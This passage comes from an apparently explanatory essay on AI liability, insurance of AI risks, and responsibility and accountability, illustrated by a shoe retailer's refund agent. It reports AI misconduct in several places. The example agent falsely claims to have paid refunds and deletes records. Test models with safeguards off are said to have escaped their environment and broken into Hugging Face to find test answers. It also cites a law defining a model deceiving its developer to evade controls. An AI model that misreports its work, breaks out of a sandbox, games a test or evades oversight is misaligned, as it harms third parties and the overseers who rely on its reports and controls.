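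The proposal also works only if small accidents are fairly common. If the chance in the example were 5%, the award would have to be $3.6 billion, more than the developer has. A danger that gives no warning before the catastrophe would never produce a case. This seems a serious limit, since one danger that worries people concerned about catastrophe is an AI system that hides its behaviour until it is powerful enough to cause great harm. Weil's approach is better suited to cases where a model first does something alarming on a small scale, such as breaking into one company's network without being told to.

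Even then, the proposal works only if someone outside the developer learns of the accident. A company that discovered such an accident first could save $1.8 billion by keeping quiet, so the proposal would need a separate duty to report accidents, with penalties heavy enough to outweigh that saving.

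## Insurance: which AI harms can be priced and covered

Victims who win damages get paid only if the company they sued has the money or someone else has promised to pay. That promise usually comes from liability insurance, in which the company pays a yearly premium and the insurer pays claims against the company up to a limit. Whether an insurer will cover an AI system depends a good deal on what kind of harm it expects the system to cause.

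### What makes a risk insurable

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 retailers like the one with the refund agent. Each has a 2% yearly chance of a £3 million loss, independent of the others. The insurer should expect 200 claims a year, costing £600 million. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 14 claims, so in about 19 years out of 20 the insurer will receive between 172 and 228 claims. If each retailer pays £70,000, the insurer collects enough for 233 claims and runs short about one year in a hundred. Each retailer pays £10,000 more than its expected loss to avoid a small chance of ruin.

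Now suppose all 10,000 use the same model, and the 2% is the chance that a bad update makes every agent delete records in the same week. The expected cost is still £600 million a year. But on average the insurer pays nothing in 49 years out of 50 and owes £30 billion in the other. To be sure of paying, it would need about £27 billion of investors' money in reserve. If investors wanted an extra 8% a year for the risk of losing it, each retailer's premium would be about £280,000, more than four times its expected loss. Signing up more retailers would only increase the total the insurer might owe.

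An insurer therefore wants many similar cases that go wrong independently, losses it can measure, and a maximum loss it could survive. In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, expanded conditions like these into nine criteria that the industry still uses. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied them to generative AI in October 2025. It found three violated, five in doubt and one met, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Two of the violations involve the maximum possible loss and the insurer's ignorance of how its customers use AI. In one passage Allen identifies the third as the average loss, and in another as the frequency of losses.

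To show that AI has no stable average loss, Allen lists losses ranging from C$812 in the Air Canada case to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and attributes them all to systems that confidently generate false content. That single explanation is a stretch, because the list also includes $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to criminals using a deepfake, and neither a fraud nor a copyright dispute is much like a chatbot misquoting an airline's policy. An insurer would put them in separate lines of business, as it already does with burglary and libel, and the average loss might stabilize faster in some lines than in others.

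| | Wrong refund | Flaw in one widely used model | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many similar cases | Yes | Many victims, but one cause | None so far |
| Independent of one another | Mostly, across shops | No | No |
| Measurable loss | Yes | Partly | Barely |
| Bounded maximum | Yes | Only if the insurer caps each policy | No |

A single wrong refund by an AI system is easy to price but hardly worth insuring, since a shop can pay for a £60 mistake itself. Many wrong refunds in one month might be worth covering. Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, has sold such cover since 2018. It agrees an accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays if the AI system does worse.

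In the £30 billion case, a flaw in one model hits thousands of businesses. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, whom Allen quotes, says insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". An insurer can protect itself by capping what it pays on each policy, but the retailers then bear any loss above the cap.

**A catastrophe** fails on every count, though missing data is not the biggest obstacle. Commercial nuclear power had almost no accident record in the 1970s, yet insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor years, while a government report estimated one in 20,000. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, says the insurers had the right order of magnitude. AI is harder to assess because developers replace their models every few months, whereas a reactor stays much the same for decades.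 Even with a perfect estimate, an insurer would still need enough money to pay the claims. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests raising it through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their investment if a specified disaster happens. These bonds bring in more capital, but somebody still has to define the disaster and persuade investors that the estimate of its odds is sound.

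### When insurers act as regulators

Because an insurer pays for the accidents it covers, it has a reason to prevent them. It can refuse to cover careless customers, attach conditions to the policy, send inspectors, or charge more for dangerous practices. Requiring a clerk to approve every deletion cuts the retailer's chance of failure to 0.5%, so an insurer could lower the premium from £70,000 a year to £25,000 if the retailer adopted that rule. The retailer's director might have chosen the same rule alone, but the insurer also has claims records from 9,999 other shops.

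Insurers have encouraged safety before. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, gives the example of Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, which encouraged people in Philadelphia to build in brick in 1752. Trout also credits insurers' inspectors with much of a 50% fall in American workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after new laws had made employers pay for accidents. Other things changed in American factories over that period, so insurers were probably not the only cause.

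Insurance can also discourage precautions, because a retailer with full cover has less reason to pay for the clerk's time. Economists call this **moral hazard**. The retailers with the riskiest agents are also the keenest to buy cover, which is **adverse selection**. Insurers can limit both problems if they can see what their customers do, but with AI they mostly can't. In a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London market, which Allen cites, the organisers admitted that most answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data".

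Some insurers have started asking companies for records of bias tests and human oversight, according to David Halbreich, a lawyer for policyholders interviewed in *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026). A company's answers can become warranties, which let the insurer refuse a claim if the answers turn out to be untrue. For example, if a retailer writes "a clerk approves every deletion" but drops the rule when it is busy, its insurer may refuse a claim. This gives the retailer a strong reason to keep the rule, as long as its staff remember what it told the insurer.

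People who study cyber insurance disagree about how well this works. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI site, credits cyber insurers' long questionnaires and discounts with raising security standards. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers competed on price, asked shallow questions and paid ransoms that kept the criminals in business. Trout is more hopeful, but acknowledges that after some breaches, lawyers supplied by insurers stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because written findings could prove negligence. Since insurers pay for claims rather than harm, hiding evidence can reduce claims at a lower cost than fixing the fault. Trout proposes disclosure rules and, for catastrophes, strict liability. Trout also says that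 cyber insurers have improved and now scan customers' systems continuously.

Insurance reduces harm overall only if its good effect outweighs the moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that this is most likely where companies were too careless to begin with. A shop whose AI agent mishandles refunds already loses customers, so an insurer can add little. Developers of the most capable models have weaker reasons to be careful, because they are racing each other, safety research by one helps its rivals for free, and young companies tend to neglect rare disasters. Trout concludes that insurers could do the most good by covering catastrophes that hurt people other than the developer's customers, but that is the cover they least want to sell.

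### What insurers would cover in 2026

Since 1 January 2026, US insurers have been able to add a ready-made exclusion for generative AI to commercial general liability policies, the standard cover for injuries and property damage to others. The exclusion was written by the Insurance Services Office, which is part of the data company Verisk and unrelated to the ISO that publishes management standards. By September, more than 60 insurance groups had asked state regulators to allow AI exclusions, mostly Verisk's, and regulators had approved over 80% of the requests. Allen's list of the groups that made those requests includes Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine, W.R. Berkley, Great American and Fairfax.

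An insurer can file for an exclusion without using it. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately and presented the filing as a way to keep its options open.

W.R. Berkley's proposed wording is the broadest. It excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Suppose the shoe retailer's general liability policy had a clause like that, and the woman with the heated slippers sued over her burns. If her lawyer wrote that an AI agent had deleted her address, the insurer could refuse to pay. A lawyer who wants a defendant with money would therefore try to avoid mentioning the agent, which is a strange incentive for a policy to create. Allen thinks the wording goes too far, and that seems right.

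Allen also reproduces a grid, which the Geneva Association adapted from work by Aon, that sets 14 AI risks against eight kinds of business policy. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count overstates the gap in cover, because most losses belong under only one or two kinds of policy. Nobody expects a policy on stolen data to cover hiring discrimination, with or without AI. The remaining 22 combinations are enough to cover every risk at least once, but they are unevenly spread. Some risks have no cover under any policy, while injuries, privacy breaches and discriminatory hiring tools are each covered by at least one.

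Much of the existing cover is "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies are like this and warns of disputes. For example, the retailer's cyber policy may cover damage by a "user". If it defines a user as an employee or contractor, damage by the refund agent may not be covered, because the agent is neither. Many liability policies are also **claims-made**, which means they cover claims that arrive during the policy year, whenever the mistake happened. A retailer that had silent cover in 2025 and accepted an AI exclusion in 2026 could therefore have no cover for a 2025 mistake that a customer discovers in 2026.

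Verisk said in July that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents. A few specialists are selling the cover that others are removing.

| Insurer or product | What it covers | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re, aiSure | AI that performs below an agreed level | The two sides must agree on a measure first |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false output, breaches of regulation | Up to $25 million per customer |
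| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | AI agents | Up to $50 million; certification and quarterly outside tests |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | Claims-made |
| AXA XL, addition to its cyber policy | Poisoned data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU AI Act | Not for users of other companies' services, such as ChatGPT |

Allen calls these limits small, and they are small for a bank or a hospital chain. But the shoe retailer expects a bad failure to cost it £3 million, so $25 million of cover would be plenty if it could pass the insurer's checks. AXA XL's product might not help it at all, because the retailer rents its model from a developer.

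### What the developers can't insure

By October 2025, OpenAI had arranged insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, according to a Financial Times report that Allen cites. That is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not pay all of that settlement.

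EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) paraphrases Anthropic's prospectus as warning that a single insurer or even the whole industry might lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover the harm from a severe incident. Testing and incident reports might give insurers the expertise to estimate the odds, but insurers would also need the capacity to pay, which means having the £27 billion.

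Sellers also found that Anthropic has given **uncapped indemnities**, which are promises to cover somebody else's legal losses with no upper limit. According to Allen, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google promise to protect business customers against intellectual property claims. If a court decided that a model's output infringed copyright, thousands of customers could invoke that promise in the same month. The developer would then be like the insurer covering 10,000 retailers that use one model, but without having collected premiums.

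For most other harms, the contracts protect the developer instead. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and Allen says OpenAI's competitors have similar terms. If the shoe retailer pays £2,000 a month for its model, it could recover at most £24,000 of its £3 million loss from the developer, even if the developer was entirely to blame.

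Rich developers can bear the risk themselves instead of insuring it. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before its share sale, more than 400 times OpenAI's reported cover. But he also put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion, so if the company failed, accident victims would have to compete with very large suppliers for its assets. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered a **captive**, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. A captive usefully sets money aside, but it adds no outside money unless it buys cover from another insurer. It is also unlikely to tell its parent to stop a risky activity.

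### The CSIS proposals

Allen's paper asks the US government for four things:

1. **An incident database.** Companies would report AI failures to NIST anonymously, in return for some protection from enforcement, as pilots already report near misses. Severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure would have to be reported by law.
2. **A working group on exclusions.** State and federal officials would recommend how broad the wording should be, map the gaps, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI.
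3. **A federal backstop for catastrophes**, in layers. Allen borrows rough figures from an industry report: about $500 million of private cover, then a pool in the low tens of billions that the industry funds, and only then public money.
4. **Licensed verifiers.** Independent organisations would check AI systems against published standards, so that insurers no longer have to take a customer's word for it.

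The database has the widest support. Even Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers will make AI safer, want one with compulsory reporting. It would help most with frequent failures such as refund errors, but data on those can't be used to estimate the odds of a catastrophe. For catastrophes, officials could copy an exercise from terrorism insurance. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes how the US Treasury invents a detailed attack every year and asks insurers what it would cost them.

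The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worry is exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a separate market will grow, as it did for cyber risks. Allen replies that if they are right, the backstop would cost nothing because it would never pay out. This overlooks moral hazard. Once the law passes, a developer that expects the government to pay for the worst accidents has less reason to prevent them. Making the industry pay before the government does reduces this problem, which is why Allen prefers the layered model of nuclear power to the US terrorism programme.

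The verifiers are the most contentious part. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, paid for Allen's paper. Weil, the law professor who wants punitive damages for near misses, objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, much as banks shopped around for friendly credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen answers that verifiers would need a public licence and could not own shares in the companies they check. Those rules help, but developers would still pay the verifiers who check them.

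Under an Ohio bill, still in committee in August, courts would presume that the owner of a verified AI system is not liable for the harms the verifier checked for. A victim could defeat the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the owner engaged in intentional misconduct, lied to the verifier, or hid a serious risk found later. Proof of ordinary carelessness would no longer be enough, so fewer people could win a case against the company, and insurers would find it easier to cover. Connecticut has enacted a milder version, in which a court only gives verification some weight as evidence. It allows up to five licensed verifiers from July 2027.

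### A mutual owned by the developers

Trout prefers a **mutual**, an insurer owned by its customers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others would pay premiums based on their riskiness and level of activity, and the mutual would cover catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Members would share the cost of one another's accidents, so each would want to know what the others were doing. Trout returned to the idea in September with Rune Kvist and Dattani in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026). In that version, the mutual would also enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, though the research behind the original proposal predates the job.

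The nuclear industry has a mutual insurer, and so do many of the largest American law firms, which Oxford Law Blogs (2025) offers as a precedent. The law firms insure one another even though they compete fiercely.

AI developers are harder to pool than nuclear plants, which can't easily move to a less demanding insurer, or law firms, whose worst mistakes won't bankrupt the profession. If five developers put $2 billion each into a mutual insurer, it would have $10 billion, half the cost of the $20 billion accident from the discussion of liability. The mutual might not be able to collect more from its members afterwards, because an accident that size could wipe out the value of every AI company at once. If the members use similar methods, their risks are also correlated, so pooling spreads the risk less.

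The mutual's influence over developers depends on being able to turn a reckless one away. US law exempts insurers from much of antitrust law but not from the ban on boycotts, so, as Trout notes, the mutual could not exclude members arbitrarily. A developer that didn't like the rules could also stay out. If voluntary membership fails, Trout would have the government require catastrophe cover and stop developers from meeting the requirement with a captive, an insurer they own themselves. A proposal in Lawfare would instead make the leading developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them can't pay, which would give them a reason to form a mutual without being required to.

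Trout responds to the worry that developers would go easy on themselves by arguing that no single member would control the board. But all the members would share an interest in low premiums and in keeping embarrassing incidents private, and people who might be harmed would have no seat on it. Even so, the mutual would have reviewers that no ordinary insurer has at present, namely engineers from rival companies who understand the technology and stand to lose money if they approve something without proper scrutiny.

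### Who bears the rest

Many companies will go on using AI without insurance cover, some of them without knowing it. Allen argues that refusing to cover an activity comes close to banning it, and compares AI to oil tankers, which can't dock without insurance. That may be true of a hospital whose lenders insist on cover, but nobody checks a shoe shop's policy before it switches on a refund agent. Losses that policies exclude will fall on whoever can't pass them to someone else by contract.

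The retailer would bear most of the loss from its £3 million failure. A large chain can absorb that, but a small shop might close, leaving customers who are waiting for refunds to join its other creditors.

People with no contract have even less protection. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills with their safeguards switched off when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked for a full log of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing power for shared defences. By early September, OpenAI had not agreed.

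Insurance would cover hardly any of the loss from a catastrophe. Trout cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. If someone used AI to cause an equally costly pandemic, a $30 billion industry pool and all of Anthropic's $131 billion would cover about 1% of the American losses. Taxpayers might cover some of the remainder, and the people who fell ill or lost their work would bear the rest.

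## Responsibility and accountability: taking on a duty and answering for harm

After the break-in, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for computing power, which would have been a form of compensation, and for the log, which would have been an explanation. No insurer can supply an explanation. People who suffer harm often want both, and a company may pay them partly to avoid ever having to explain itself.

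### An actor and a forum

Companies use "accountability" so loosely in their policies that it can mean little more than good behaviour. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, which an organisation has if it behaves well, from accountability as a mechanism through which someone else can call the organisation to account. A company can therefore claim the virtue even if nobody can call it to account.

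Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article on European Union institutions. An *actor* must explain and justify its conduct to a *forum*, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. A developer's safety committee and a court can both be forums, though very different ones.

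| Element | Safety committee | Court |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The developer's managers and researchers | The company that the victim sues |
| Forum | Members whom the company appoints | A judge, and sometimes a jury |
| Source of the obligation | Company policy, which the company can change | Law; a defendant that ignores the case can lose by default |
| Explanation | Test results and a case for releasing the model | Sworn testimony, and internal documents that the other side demands |
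| Questions | About any danger, ideally before release | About the harm in the claim, often years later |
| Judgement | Advice or approval, usually in private | A ruling, usually in public |
| Consequences | A delayed release, a lost job or nothing | Damages, or an order to change something |

Bovens accepts that an actor can impose the obligation on itself, so a committee can pass the test if its members can act on a bad answer. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) notes that when OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in 2024, the members included its chief executive, Sam Altman. He therefore sat in the forum while running the company that had to answer to it. That September OpenAI turned it into a board committee that excluded Altman and could delay a release. This was a clear improvement, but neither version gave a seat to the people a model might hurt. *Accountability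 in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) argues that anyone harmed by someone else's faulty conduct almost always deserves a place in the forum, in person or through a representative.

Courts give victims a role in holding a defendant to account. Bovens calls legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because courts judge conduct against detailed standards, although the standards for chatbots are still unsettled. A court hears the defendant's explanation only if the case lasts long enough. Character Technologies agreed to settle with Megan Garcia before any jury heard the evidence, and a settlement can compensate a family without the company having to answer most of the questions.

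Accountability differs from merely providing information because it includes the possibility of consequences. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, illustrates this with Magna Carta, which in 1215 let 25 barons demand redress from the king of England and use force if he refused. The pope annulled it about ten weeks later. Kun thinks neither the market nor the law is yet strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable.

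Publishing a safety framework is therefore not enough for accountability, because nobody in particular has to read it, ask about it or act on it. Asking users for feedback is not enough either, because Bovens classes that as participation, which may improve a decision but does not make anyone justify it afterwards.

Responsibility usually comes before accountability. A head of IT with a duty to keep refund tools from deleting records might neglect it for years without having to account for it. A chief executive may, because of her position, have to answer for a password she has never heard of. Bovens notes that French, German, Spanish and Dutch have no exact equivalent of "accountability" as distinct from "responsibility", which probably makes EU documents harder to write.

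The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns against a different confusion, between responsibility and liability. If a company thinks only about who will have to pay, it can overlook the duties that come with a person's job.

### What three developers wrote

De and colleagues studied how AI developers describe safety to the public. They used market-share data to choose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, three companies with popular general-purpose chatbots. They dropped Microsoft because most of its documents were written for other businesses.

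They then searched each company's website for pages containing "harm", "responsibility", "trust", "safety", "transparency", "accountability" or "mitigation". They took the top 25 results for each company and removed duplicates, marketing and pages by outside authors. This left 75 documents, of which 38 were updates such as posts about new policies, 28 were opinion pieces and nine were help or research pages.

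The team used critical discourse analysis, which examines how language creates or protects power. One researcher drafted a list of codes, such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations". Two researchers separately tested the codes on samples and revised them, and then the first researcher coded all 75 documents. The team also looked for what the companies left out.

The companies spread responsibility widely. They would test their models, users would follow the rules and not trust the output too much, governments would act promptly, and outside researchers would collaborate. OpenAI even declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A person who is owed a fiduciary duty can normally go to court to enforce it. Humanity can't, so OpenAI has claimed a very large responsibility with no forum where it would have to answer for a breach.

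The companies were much vaguer about accountability, which De and colleagues define as Bovens does. The documents did not make clear who would face consequences when a model harmed someone. Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law, because the wrong rules might "place unfair blame, stifle innovation, or even reduce safety". It wanted thorough research to establish that existing law had failed before governments changed it.

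The finding is believable, but it is partly a result of where the researchers looked. Companies seldom say in blog posts about safety who will pay for an accident. They put that in contracts and, as Anthropic did, in a prospectus. Both kinds of document can be quite specific, usually in ways that favor the company.

The interpretation is also hard to prove wrong. De and colleagues tend to see a company as building authority when it claims responsibility and as diffusing accountability when it shares responsibility. Even when Google wrote that leaving the most contentious uses of AI to companies would be "undemocratic", De and colleagues read the statement as strengthening Google's authority over everything else. A promise to explain a certain kind of failure to a named body by a fixed date would avoid both criticisms, and a follow-up study could easily search for such promises and count them.

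De and colleagues also acknowledge that they covered only three large companies and saw no internal documents, and that their readings depend on judgement and may not generalise. They finished collecting documents in July 2025, before California passed a law that requires large developers to report critical safety incidents. The companies may write differently now that the law defines what they must report and to whom.

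### Four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making it harder to hold anyone accountable, and identified four barriers. She started from Joel Feinberg's account of blame, under which a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it and their conduct was at fault. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, have since revisited the four barriers for AI.

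When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to tell who caused it. This is the problem of **many hands**. The developer's training, the retailer's password and the clerk's instruction all contributed to the refund disaster. Bovens lists four ways for a forum to handle the problem inside an organisation. It can call to account the organisation itself, the person at the top, any member on behalf of the rest, or each person for her own contribution. Judging each person's contribution is the fairest but requires the most investigation. Courts often hold the organisation itself to account, which is why a customer can sue the retailer without knowing who created the password. The retailer and the developer can still blame each other.

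**Bugs** obscure whether anyone was at fault, because an error looks like bad luck if everybody accepts that software has bugs. People now make the same excuse by saying that language models sometimes make things up. That was already true when the retailer gave one permission to delete records.

People can also use the **computer as a scapegoat**, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot. The last barrier is **ownership without liability**, where a company keeps control of its software but uses the terms of service to disclaim responsibility. This barrier can apply even when everyone knows exactly who was at fault. OpenAI's standard terms are a partial example, since they limit a business customer's claim to twelve months of fees.

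Law has weakened the last two barriers in places. The tribunal in Air Canada's case rejected the airline's attempt to blame its chatbot, and the EU's new product liability rules stop companies from using contracts to avoid liability under them. The problem of many hands seems harder to solve through legislation, since a retailer that buys an AI agent may be adding itself to a group that already includes a developer, a cloud host and several plugin makers.

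### The responsibility gap

All four barriers presuppose that somebody is to blame, and make it hard to find that person or hold them to account. A more radical argument holds that sometimes nobody is to blame. *Responsibility Gaps*, a review article, describes a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility our theories let us assign and how much we strongly feel somebody should bear.

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), introduced the idea for machines that learn. The argument has six steps:

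1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to act differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has that control. The manual tells the operator what to expect. If she burns down her house with a candle, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
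3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. People often can't supervise such a machine, because it is too fast, it has better information or supervision would cost too much.
5. Some of the harm it does will therefore come from behaviour that nobody controlled, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for that harm.
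6. Society is not going to give up these machines, so it has to deal with the gap.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. He misses a meeting, at great expense. The manufacturer can say that the lift had adjusted its own program since leaving the factory.

The third step doesn't quite fit the refund agent, since a typical language model does not retrain itself while processing refunds. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that a system can produce a responsibility gap without learning anything. It may be too opaque for its users to understand, or involve so many organisations that nobody could have predicted how their parts would interact, and large bureaucracies produced gaps in these ways long before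 AI.

But people chose to build the machine and to switch it on. Matthias grants in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but calls that "a different point", though it seems to be the main one. The owner of a dog that bites one visitor in ten can't predict which visitor it will bite next, and nobody would accept that as an excuse. Likewise, a retailer that knows Advani's one-in-ten figure for false claims of success can't predict which refund will go wrong, but it can decide whether to check refunds.

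Matthias objects that a statistic doesn't guarantee that no error will occur, and so doesn't help to assign responsibility when one does. That would follow if responsibility required predicting each error. It is more natural to say that the retailer is responsible for taking the risk of an error, and that an error then happened.

This reply has limits, because the choice to use the machine may have been reasonable. Suppose the retailer had removed the password, tested the agent and checked a sample of refunds every day, and a customer still lost money through a failure no one had seen before. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller's argument that we can tolerate such cases in AI as we do with bridges, which occasionally collapse although everyone took proper care. We accept those collapses if the builders made the risk as low as they could. Santoni de Sio and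 Mecacci agree that some gaps are tolerable, but object that engineers know what proper care means for a bridge, while people still disagree about what it means for AI.

The objection is fair for a model with new and poorly understood abilities. But it does little to excuse the retailer in the original story, since advice against handing out unnecessary passwords is much older than language models. Even where nobody is to blame, the law can make someone compensate the customer, as it does under strict liability.

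Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's larger complaint is that "responsibility" covers several things, any of which can be missing without the others. Matthias's gap is in **culpability**, or deserved blame. A gap in **moral accountability** arises when people can't explain their own decisions to each other, as when a doctor passes on a diagnosis from software that neither she nor its designers can explain. A gap in **public accountability** opens when a government hands decisions to software and citizens can't get an explanation from the officials or from the contractor who runs it, as has happened to some American welfare claimants. A gap in **active responsibility** arises when engineers or managers don't realise that preventing harm is part of their job, or lack the ability or motivation to do it.

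If everyone at the retailer assumed that someone else was checking the agent, several people may be culpable because nobody took on that duty. Some philosophers think this is typical of AI, and that we have too many responsible people to choose from rather than too few.

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) try to prove that a gap in responsibility must open once AI agents become independent enough. Their argument relies heavily on two of their four conditions for a fair system. Nobody's share of the responsibility may exceed what they could foresee, and the shares must add up to the whole. As a simplified example, suppose foresight allows at most 10% for the clerk, 50% for the retailer and 25% for the developer, and the agent can bear none. The shares add up to at most 85%, so at least 15% of the responsibility belongs to no one. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that, in their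 model, no way of assigning responsibility to individuals can meet all four conditions when people and sufficiently autonomous agents keep reacting to one another.

The theorem is only as persuasive as its conditions, and one of them, that shares of responsibility add up to the whole, is open to doubt. That condition rules out pure accidents by definition. Even Matthias, who takes responsibility gaps seriously, accepts that when a remotely controlled vehicle falls into a hole on Mars through nobody's fault, society bears the cost. Courts can also hold several defendants liable together for one harm without assigning each an exact share, and Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest this as a model for autonomous agents.

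Another proposal is to let people take legal action against the agent itself. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) bases this on maritime law, which lets a court seize a ship and sell it when the owner is out of reach. The ship does not need to be conscious for this to work. Leibo and colleagues describe an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. A court could take any money such an agent had. The refund agent has no money and its owner is easy to find, so customers would gain nothing from suing it, and the retailer might use it to avoid blame.

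### The clerk and the rogue agent

Suppose the retailer's board asks for a report on what went wrong and receives two drafts. One says that the clerk failed to verify the agent's work, and the other says that the agent went rogue.

The first draft may put the clerk in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a **moral crumple zone**. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system at the operator's expense.

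Responsibility can be hard to judge, as a 2018 case shows. An Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but they brought no criminal case against Uber. Vasquez had been looking at a phone, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat. But federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of its drivers, and the company had earlier cut the crew in each car from two people to one.

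How much blame the clerk deserves depends on what she could see and do. Only 260 of the 400 refunds had gone through, so if she had looked up five at random, she would have had about an 88% chance (1 − 0.65⁵) of finding at least one unpaid. If she had access to the payment records and instructions to check them, she deserves some of the blame for the late refunds. If she had only the closing message, the first draft is unfair to her. Its treatment of the deleted records is unfair to her either way, because she did not choose the password and checking afterwards could not have stopped the deletion.

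*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) criticises the second draft for a mistake it calls the mirror image of the one Elish describes. The machine takes the blame, and the people behind it go unnoticed. Singhal argues that a model's judgement comes from the people who produced its training data, ranked its outputs and wrote its guiding principles. People also set the thresholds that determine which safeguards surround it. A model that "goes rogue" has crossed a line people drew, in a situation they failed to foresee, so in Singhal's view the term blames the machine for a lapse in human judgement.

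This works very well for the deletion. The retailer had set no limits for the agent to break, so "went rogue" is inaccurate. The second draft also leaves out the managers who let nine days pass without a check.

The false report is a harder case for Singhal. Nobody at the developer wanted the model to say it had paid refunds when it had not, and the rewards that may have taught it to do so were meant to produce something else. Singhal accepts that training can produce behaviour no contributor anticipated. In that case the model's behaviour is a real part of the explanation, and an engineer who refused to discuss it for fear of excusing someone would have trouble fixing it.

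Tracing responsibility to everyone who shaped the model isn't much use either. Someone who wrote a boastful forum post in 2011 may have contributed slightly to an agent that overstates its work, but no one would ask that person to explain the missing refunds. Singhal says people should answer according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. These tests are mostly enough to assign responsibility, and they point to the developer and the retailer, whom the lawyer was already considering.

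Singhal's criticism extends to safety frameworks and the laws that build on them. California's law, for example, defines a critical safety incident to include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Singhal objects that the definition omits whoever prompted, deployed or configured the model. But the law requires the developer to report the incident, so it does not hold the model responsible for the behaviour it describes. The complaint that developers choose their own thresholds and then judge their own safeguards is stronger. Singhal would require a developer that keeps its methods secret to prove that its model did not cause a reported harm. A more modest proposal is that incident reports should record who made the decisions, as well as what the model did.

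The retailer's board could adopt that rule at once. A third draft would then name the person who approved the password, the person who decided against a confirmation step, and anyone whose job was to check. It would be less comfortable to read than the other two drafts, especially if it named board members.

### Whom people blame

A 2020 study by Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues offers some evidence about which of the first two drafts the public would believe. They asked people about imaginary car crashes in which a main driver was at the wheel and a second driver could take over. Either driver could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine sharing a car both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient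 towards faulty automated cars. The clerk has reason to worry too, because she failed to check and the agent gave a false report, so both made mistakes.

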